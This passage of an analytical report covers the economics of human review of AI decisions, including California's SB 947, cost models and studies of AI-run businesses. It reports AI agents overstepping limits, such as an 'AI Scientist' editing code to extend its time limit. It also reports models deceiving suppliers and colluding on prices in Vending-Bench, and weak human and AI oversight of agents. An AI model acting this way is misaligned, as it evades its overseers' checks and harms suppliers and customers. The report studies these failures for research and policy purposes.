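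California passed a narrower law on 30 September 2026, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027 and forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

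Once enforcement officials show that an employer used a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. This helps employees who can't see how the firm made its decision. But the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If the system dismissed a handler because a database credited her work to a colleague, a reviewer who looked only at that database would make the same mistake. The statute also doesn't set a minimum time for the review or require tests of whether reviewers catch errors.

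The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $40, the penalty alone justifies the review only if the chance of getting caught is above 8 percent. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for punitive damages and legal fees, which may matter more, but the statute doesn't let employees sue on their own. A collective agreement can waive the whole law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

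### When the required reviewer only adds cost

Suppose the law requires a person to review every hard claim, and the system still errs on 16 percent of them. Reviewers who seldom find a mistake may stop looking closely. The table includes a $40 review that catches 25 percent of the system's errors and a $4 glance that catches 5 percent.

| Arrangement | Total cost per hard claim | Cost to the insurer if φ is 0.5 |
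|---|---|---|
| Handler decides | $60 | $50 |
| AI system decides alone | $80 | $40 |
| System decides, inattentive $40 review | $100 | $70 |
| System decides, $4 glance | $80 | $42 |

The inattentive review has the highest total cost to all parties, with $40 for the review and $60 in losses from the remaining errors. A review at that price must catch more than half of the system's errors to be better than no review, and more than three quarters to be better than letting the handler decide.

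The law's effect depends on the cheapest way to comply with it. If the insurer had to spend $40 on each review, it would do better to let its handlers decide, which is also best for everyone together. But if a $4 glance is enough, the insurer will choose that, and the law will add a signature to each refusal while preventing almost no errors. Full liability would avoid this. The insurer would have to pay for its errors, bringing the cost of the glance option to $80, so it would choose the handler at $60 even without the law.

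Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong, that the evidence shows they mostly can't do. He argues that the policies also make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies and suppliers blame the person overseeing the algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before using the algorithm.

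Involving a person may be useful for reasons other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and slowing a process down. A household may value speaking to somebody who can explain a refusal, even if that person rarely changes it. But this doesn't justify telling the household that the person makes the decision safe.

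Passi and Singh (2026) also reply by asking what overseers need. Their paper, *The Oversight Fallacy*, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They agree that users can become "liability sponges" who absorb the blame for failures others caused. But they expect human oversight to remain necessary, because agents can fail both when they turn a goal into a plan and when they carry out the plan. One of their examples is Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which tried to edit the code to extend the time limit when some of its experiments took too long.

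According to Passi and Singh, overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control how it behaves, and step in soon enough to prevent harm. A handler who has a button for stopping refusals still lacks some of what she needs if she can't see which files the agent searched or has only 72 seconds to decide. Passi and Singh want makers to provide better records and controls, and firms to provide time, training and authority. Green's argument is compatible with this, but Green would also require evidence, before the system goes into use, that the overseers catch errors.

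A regulator could combine the two approaches by testing whether reviewers catch errors. It could plant errors in a sample of the insurer's files and allow the required $40 review only if reviewers caught more than three quarters of those errors. Otherwise, handlers would have to decide the claims without seeing the system's answer. This rule would be harder to satisfy with just a signature than one that only requires a person to be present.

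### Rewarding firms that keep people skilled

A regulator can test whether a firm's people can still catch errors. Bauer studies whether a firm could instead prove this to its clients by accepting more liability. Clients can't judge human skill from ordinary work, because the AI system makes everyone's work look good. But a promise to pay for failures costs a firm less if its people can correct them.

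Suppose the insurer wants an outside firm to handle its hard claims, and the AI system fails on 16 percent of them. A firm with skilled staff corrects three quarters of the failures, and one with unskilled staff corrects a quarter. The insurer can prove half of the remaining failures. A promise to pay $1,000 for each proven failure then costs the skilled firm $20 per claim and the unskilled firm $60. If the promise lets a firm charge $40 more per claim, only the skilled firm gains by making it. The extra fee rewards that firm for keeping its staff skilled, without a subsidy.

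Clients can infer a firm's skill from the promise only if they would sue if it were broken, the firm could afford to pay, and the law allows a large enough sum. The firm also has to bear the cost itself. Britain's National Health Service pools negligence claims without adjusting each provider's premium to its own risk, so in Bauer's model clients there can learn nothing about skill from a larger promise. Letting premiums vary with risk, or making each provider pay the first part of every claim, could make the promise informative again.

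Bauer calibrated the model for five occupations under the laws of five countries. For software contracts negotiated individually in Germany, the signal works for a fairly skilled provider only if the contract is worth between about €5,800 and €14,800. In the US settings, promises never separate skilled firms from unskilled ones. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, presents these results as illustrations rather than estimates. His ranking of legal systems usually did not hold when he varied his assumptions.

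The contracts firms sign are evidence that suppliers aren't using the signal. If 96 percent of liability limits equal the fees, buyers can't use them to tell which supplier has kept its people skilled. Bauer's calculations suggest that a limit of this size is too small to work as a signal in any of the settings he examined. Larger limits might work, but he knows of no study that measures whether business buyers would pay more for them.

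Even a working signal would benefit only firms that had already paid to maintain their employees' skill. An insurer's claims handlers would still need regular practice without the AI system, and households would have to notice the insurer's promise when choosing a policy. The signal is more likely to work for a firm that sells to other businesses, because its clients buy often, read contracts and can afford to sue.

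## How to build such a model and test it for safety

Liability, taxes and review rules all work by changing what the insurer chooses. To tell whether a rule makes anyone safer, a researcher also has to work out how that choice affects households and whether people could still take over if the AI system failed. Many of the economic models stop at the firm's profit or total output, so they need a few more steps to answer these two questions.

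### From one decision to four safety outcomes

For the invented insurer, the procedure would be:

1. Pick one decision, narrow enough for a single error rate to describe it. "Pay or refuse a hard claim" is narrow enough. "Claims handling" isn't, because it mixes hard claims with ordinary ones.
2. List who or what could make the decision. A handler could decide alone, the system could decide alone, or the system could propose a decision for a handler to check.
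3. State what each arrangement costs and what everyone knows, including whether the insurer can see if a handler really checked.
4. Say who bears the loss from each kind of error, and how soon.
5. Find the arrangement that costs the insurer least. If the cost depends on a handler's effort or a rival's prices, solve for those choices too.
6. Work out the safety outcomes under that arrangement, then repeat the exercise with other error rates and other values of φ.

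Four outcomes cover most of what can go wrong. The first is the share of decisions that no person effectively reviews. A review counts as effective if the reviewer can still change the decision and catches at least half of the errors that an auditor plants in such cases, though a regulator could set a higher standard. The second is the share of the AI's errors that people correct in time. Measuring this share requires an audit, because the total must include errors nobody noticed.

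The expected loss to outsiders is the average loss per case that falls on anyone but the firm. Fallback skill is the share of cases people get right with the system switched off, and it needs to be paired with the number of cases they could handle in a week.

A firm can do badly on one outcome and fairly well on another. Suppose the error rates are again 2 percent on ordinary claims and 22 percent on hard ones, and people review only the hard fifth of claims, catching 73 percent of the errors there. The other 80 percent of decisions get no human review, yet people catch 54 percent of all errors because most errors are in the hard claims.

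### A small model of review

In this illustrative model, the system proposes a decision on every hard claim and errs with probability p. A review costs h = $40 and catches a share d(p) of the errors, where

d(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.05).

The formula assumes that reviewers always miss at least a tenth of the errors and that they pay less attention as errors get rarer. They catch 72 percent when the system errs on 20 percent of claims, 45 percent when it errs on 5 percent, and 15 percent when it errs on 1 percent. A review prevents an average loss of d(p) × p × L, and the insurer gains only its share φ of that, so it keeps its reviewers if

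φ × d(p) × p × L ≥ h.

If L is $500 and the insurer bears the whole loss, a review is worth $72 per claim at an error rate of 20 percent and $11 at 5 percent. The insurer keeps its reviewers until the error rate falls to about 12.5 percent. If it bears only half the loss, it drops them when the error rate falls to about 21.8 percent. At 20 percent, for example, a review is worth $36 to the insurer, less than the $40 it costs. Between 12.5 and 21.8 percent, the insurer therefore automates more than is best for society.

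The table shows the insurer that bears half the loss.

| AI error rate | Value of a review to the insurer | Decisions without effective review | AI errors caught | Wrong decisions that take effect | Loss to outsiders per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $47 | 0% | 75% | 6.25% | $15.63 |
| 20% | $36 | 100% | 0% | 20% | $50.00 |
| 10% | $15 | 100% | 0% | 10% | $25.00 |
| 5% | $6 | 100% | 0% | 5% | $12.50 |

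When the system's error rate on claims falls from 25 to 20 percent, the number of wrong decisions that reach households more than triples. That number returns to its old level only when the error rate falls to 6.25 percent. A supplier that published only the error rate would report steady progress throughout.

If the insurer bore the whole loss, it would compensate every household, so the last column would be zero in every row. But the insurer would still have no reviewers at an error rate of 10 percent, and one household in ten would get a wrong decision and have to wait for compensation.

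To model fallback skill, suppose also that handlers who review claims decide 96 percent correctly on their own, and that their accuracy falls five percentage points for each year without practice. Four years after the insurer drops review, they would get 76 percent right, fewer than a system with a 20 percent error rate would. If the insurer had also kept only two of its 16 handlers, they could decide just an eighth of the hard claims.

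Modelers should check which results depend on the made-up formula. If reviewers caught 72 percent of errors however rare the errors were, the two cut-offs would be 11.1 and 22.2 percent, so the insurer would make much the same choice. But if a law required review when the system errs on 1 percent of claims, reviewers would catch 72 percent of the errors under this assumption, compared with 15 percent under the formula. The prediction about the insurer's choice is therefore fairly robust, but the prediction about a legal requirement depends almost entirely on how attention fades as errors become rarer.

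The model also assumes that a reviewer who finds an error always corrects it. Huang and colleagues let her get the correction wrong. In their model, the chance of a right decision after review is

AI accuracy + AI error rate × chance of noticing × worker's accuracy.

For a handler who is right 96 percent of the time, this lowers the share of errors corrected from 72 to 69 percent.

### What an average error rate hides

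Suppose the insurer can choose between two systems for its 20,000 hard claims a year. The steady system gets 5 percent wrong every year. The fragile system normally gets 4 percent wrong, but each year it has a 2 percent chance of a fault that raises its error rate to 54 percent for that year.

| Wrong decisions a year | Steady system | Fragile system |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1,000 | 800 |
| Year with a fault | – | 10,800 |
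| Long-run average | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The averages are the same, but five years of records would have a 90 percent chance of containing no fault, which would make the fragile system look better. The expected loss to outsiders doesn't distinguish the two systems either. A modeller should therefore report the loss in a bad year next to the average.

The rule for keeping reviewers works poorly here. At an error rate of 4 percent, a review is worth $8 but costs $40, so an insurer following the rule would review nothing. Reviewing 20 claims a week would cost $41,600 a year. Even if reviewers caught only 40 percent of the errors in their sample, they would find an error in about one normal week out of three and about four errors in the first week of a fault.

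If the insurer then turned the system off, it would avoid almost all of the 10,000 extra wrong decisions. That is worth about $98,000 a year on average, so an insurer that bears more than about 42 percent of the loss would pay for the sample. The calculation assumes that somebody still has the fallback skill to decide the claims once the system is off.

### Two traps in a firm's own records

It is hard to estimate p and q from the insurer's files because they show outcomes mainly for paid claims and seldom reveal wrongful refusals.

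Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the study behind the bail figures that Agrawal and colleagues cite. A defendant waiting in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so nobody can see what he would have done if released. Chance largely determines which judge gets which case, but some judges release more people than others, and the researchers used this difference. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had an algorithm pick out the riskiest, and compared the result with stricter judges' decisions.

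The insurer could copy this if it assigned claims to handlers at random. Suppose a lenient handler pays 90 of 100 claims, and a strict one pays 70, of which seven turn out to be fraudulent. The system refuses the 20 it rates riskiest of the lenient handler's 90 paid claims. If only four of the remaining 70 are fraudulent, the system has done better than the strict handler with the same number of refusals. The insurer would learn nothing from this about the ten claims the lenient handler refused. To learn about those, it would have to investigate a random sample of refusals in full, or pay some of them and see how many turn out to be fraudulent.

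Even a fair comparison between a person and an algorithm can miss some of the person's goals. A judge may have released a riskier defendant because the defendant supports a family, and a claims handler may have paid a doubtful claim because the household had nowhere to sleep. An algorithm that does better than they did at limiting crime or fraud may do worse on those other goals.

The other trap is that firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't. Suppose insurers with tidy records have handlers who err on 3 percent of claims, and their error rate rises to 3.5 percent when they automate. Insurers with messy records have handlers who err on 7 percent, and they don't automate because they expect the system to do badly. A researcher who compares the two groups would conclude that AI halves the error rate, although it slightly raised the rate at every firm that adopted it.

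Comparing each insurer with its own past avoids this mistake but can introduce another if insurers automate at the same time as some other change, such as a sudden rise in claims. A lottery is safer. If a supplier has 40 insurers on its waiting list and can serve only 20 this year, it could draw lots to decide which 20 go first, then compare the two groups. The result would apply to insurers that want the system now, but perhaps not to those that buy it later because the price has fallen.

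### Field and natural experiments

Within one firm, the best test is to assign cases at random, as Jabarian and Henkel did with job interviews. The insurer could randomly divide its hard claims among handlers alone, the system alone, and the system with a reviewer, then have independent investigators establish the right answer for a sample from each group. It could also plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, and switch the system off for a few days to measure how well staff handle claims without it.

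The experiment needs more claims as the system gets better. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 16 and 4 percent, the insurer needs about 95 fully investigated claims in each group. To distinguish 5 from 4 percent, it needs about 6,700. No experiment of this kind can measure rare faults, because the insurer would need about 150 years without a fault to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of one is below 2 percent. The insurer can learn more by giving the system unusual input, such as the claims from a flood or invoices in a new format, but this only finds faults that somebody thought to test for.

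Random assignment in an experiment on real claims also means some households get a worse decision. The insurer can limit the harm by investigating every refusal in the sample before it takes effect.

Sometimes an outside event determines which decisions people make without AI. If the supplier's servers fail, claims handlers have to decide that day's claims alone, and the results show whether they still can. The comparison is unreliable if the cause of the outage also affected the claims, as when a storm cuts the power and floods houses. Laws offer a larger natural experiment. When California's rule on automated dismissals takes effect in 2027, researchers could compare the change in dismissals there with the change in states without such a rule. They would need records of how long each review took and whether it changed the outcome, because a count of signatures would show only that employers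 had complied.

### Laboratory markets

Researchers running a laboratory market can control who makes a product and what buyers know about it, which real firms seldom allow. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used such a market in *Creative destruction* to test two reasons why firms might keep people. People might know better than AI what other people will like, or customers might prefer products that a person helped make.

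The three studies included 1,025 people in the United States. In the first, 296 people each designed three small computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent, then acted as customers for other participants' games. In the second, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, only designed games. In the third, 549 people only bought games. For comparison, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same coding agent, without testing the game or improving it afterwards.

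Customers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on. A random draw then set the price, so customers had no reason to lie. The designers received the amount their customers stated.

In the first study, customers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games people designed. The professionals also did worse than the AI, but by less than the amateurs did. Customers also rated the AI's games as more creative. The difference may come from the number of ideas, since the AI's single message averaged 235 words while the professionals wrote 89 words per game in total.

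The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when customers weren't told who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they were, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without labels, customers couldn't tell the AI's games from those designed by people. Both groups of human designers had expected to beat the AI, the professionals by 17 cents, and changed their minds only after reading its idea.

This is good evidence against a large premium for human design in cheap, quick entertainment. Conlon and Schwardmann say it is less clear how far the results extend to markets such as books and music, or to scientific research. Their designers also worked for minutes instead of weeks. An insurer's customers may want a person for a different reason, such as having someone who can explain a refusal.

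The market also involved no serious harm, since a bad game wastes only a minute of the player's time. To study safety, researchers could add a third participant who loses money whenever a producer sells a faulty product, and vary how much of that loss the producer has to repay. They could then see whether producers stop paying for checks at the value of φ that the review model predicts.

### Logs of how much people supervise AI agents

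Companies that run AI agents can directly observe how people supervise them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses millions of interactions with Anthropic's Claude models. Some come from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer programs. Others are single actions, such as sending a message, that customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface.

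New users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in.

That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. In a sample of 500,000, only 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that works longer without asking has more time to make mistakes, so more interruptions could mean more errors rather than closer attention. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. A later dataset from Anthropic covers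 about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people, on average fewer than two each, so it can't show much about how individuals change.

The figures for actions through the public interface come closer to the first safety outcome. Of 998,481 sampled actions, 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent (about 8,000) seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent).

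A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can often undo a mistake. The data end in early 2026 and cover only one supplier. Most importantly, the category "involved in some way" would include the handler who signs a refusal every 72 seconds.

Testing whether such approvals are effective requires planting errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission, but this proves little, since most requests are safe. The company also had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early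 in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The illustrative formula for d(p) may therefore overestimate how many dangerous requests people catch. If 2 percent of requests are dangerous, it predicts that people catch 26 percent of them, about five times the share the testers caught late in a session. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automated check, so an independent replication would be useful, preferably with people whose own data are at risk.

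### Businesses run by AI

A few trials in which an AI agent ran a whole small business show how errors arise when nobody has narrowed the task to a single decision. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that a Claude model ran in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the start-up Andon Labs. The shop lost money in its first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, let the agent see what it had paid for its stock, and added another AI agent as chief executive.

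Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and weeks with a loss became rare. But the AI executive approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite the executive, since both agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. This is limited evidence that one AI system may be a poor check on another. Making the shop agent follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more than the executive did.

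People still had to step in. The agent offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and both agents were ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 law forbids. An employee happened to notice each of these errors, but the trial doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

The experiment was small, with seven vending machines, more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that within a year it had grown into AI-run stores and cafes. One of them is Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna has ordered stock, set prices and planned shifts since April 2026. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months, just over $60,000 of the store's $100,000 budget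 was left. Revenue was about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about the same.

These figures show that the cost of the AI can be large for a small firm. We can't conclude from them that a person would have done better, because many new shops lose money at first and this one has no human-run counterpart to compare it with.

Luna's best-known decision shows why a trial has to record who did what. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the dismissal of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy. The lab prompted it to look for the policy and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. People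 held the formal authority, and the lab's question may have influenced the outcome as much as Luna's answer did.

Tests with simulated businesses are easier to repeat. In Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and its score is the money it has after a simulated year. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* in late September 2026, with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, but it calculated that figure rather than measuring it with human players.

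The score doesn't show at whose expense a model made its profit. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. All three models deceived suppliers. Opus invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

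These three models did not collude when they competed with each other, but others did in an earlier contest. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated their prices by email, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Andon Labs could turn the benchmark into a test of external costs by subtracting suppliers' and customers' losses from each model's balance. If this changed the ranking, a firm that chose its system by profit alone would be selecting partly for dishonesty.

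### Simulations with language models as managers

Researchers can also use language models to stand in for the managers who decide whether to automate. Ten language models could each run a simulated insurer, using the numbers from the review model and an AI error rate of 20 percent. The insurer would bear the whole loss from errors in half of the runs and 50 percent of it in the other half. If the simulated managers follow the cost rule, they should keep their reviewers in the first case and drop them in the second. The simulation is more interesting when the managers must infer the error rate from complaints and messy files, because a formula can't predict what they will overlook.

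Such a simulation is cheap enough for researchers to run hundreds of times with one detail changed, but they can't assume that it shows what people would do. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved much like the decision makers in economics textbooks, but point out that those textbooks are in the models' training data. A simulated manager may drop its reviewers because the exercise resembles one in that data. Researchers could test for this by changing the story and the numbers so that the textbook answer is wrong.

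Hadfield and Koh also cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences, and a 2025 test in which almost all the models did barely better than guessing on profit-maximisation problems. Today's models are much more capable, so that result may be out of date. Hadfield and Koh also warn that a small difference between how people and AI agents behave can grow when many of them respond to each other. That warning still applies, so a simulated market can go wrong even if each simulated manager seems realistic.

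Simulating ten managers with copies of one model also doesn't produce ten independent decisions, as the shop agent and its AI chief executive showed. Using different models helps somewhat, as when Andon Labs replayed Luna's dismissal case with seven. The best check is to give the same task to a hundred human claims managers and see whether the simulation predicted their choices. Until somebody does that, simulations are most useful for finding mistakes in an experiment's design before researchers pay people to take part.

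### Which predictions have faced a test

The table lists the main predictions of the models with the test that each would need.

| Prediction | Test it needs | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that bear less of the loss drop reviewers sooner | A legal change in who pays, with audits of reviews before and after | None known |
| People catch a smaller share of errors as errors get rarer | Planted errors at several rates, assigned at random | Partly. Anthropic planted one error per session; Dell'Acqua varied the accuracy of AI advice |
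| People make less effort when the AI has the final say | Random assignment of the final say, with effort measured | None known in a firm |
| Better tools for people can make full automation less attractive | The same AI as a person's tool and as her replacement | Partly. In computer games, Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI alone did better |
| Customers pay more for human work | Random disclosure of who did the work | Yes for computer games, with no premium; none known for insurance claims |
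| People lose fallback skill without practice | Random amounts of practice, then tests without AI | Only observational studies of experienced staff, and experiments on learners |
| Rivals automate more than is best for them together | Profits after mass layoffs, compared with similar industries that did not automate | None known |
| Firms that share a system make the same errors at the same time | The same cases sent to several firms, before and after they adopt it | None known |
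| AI agents that pursue profit impose losses on outsiders | Trials that record what suppliers, customers and staff lose | Partly. Andon Labs found deception in simulations but did not include suppliers' losses in the score |
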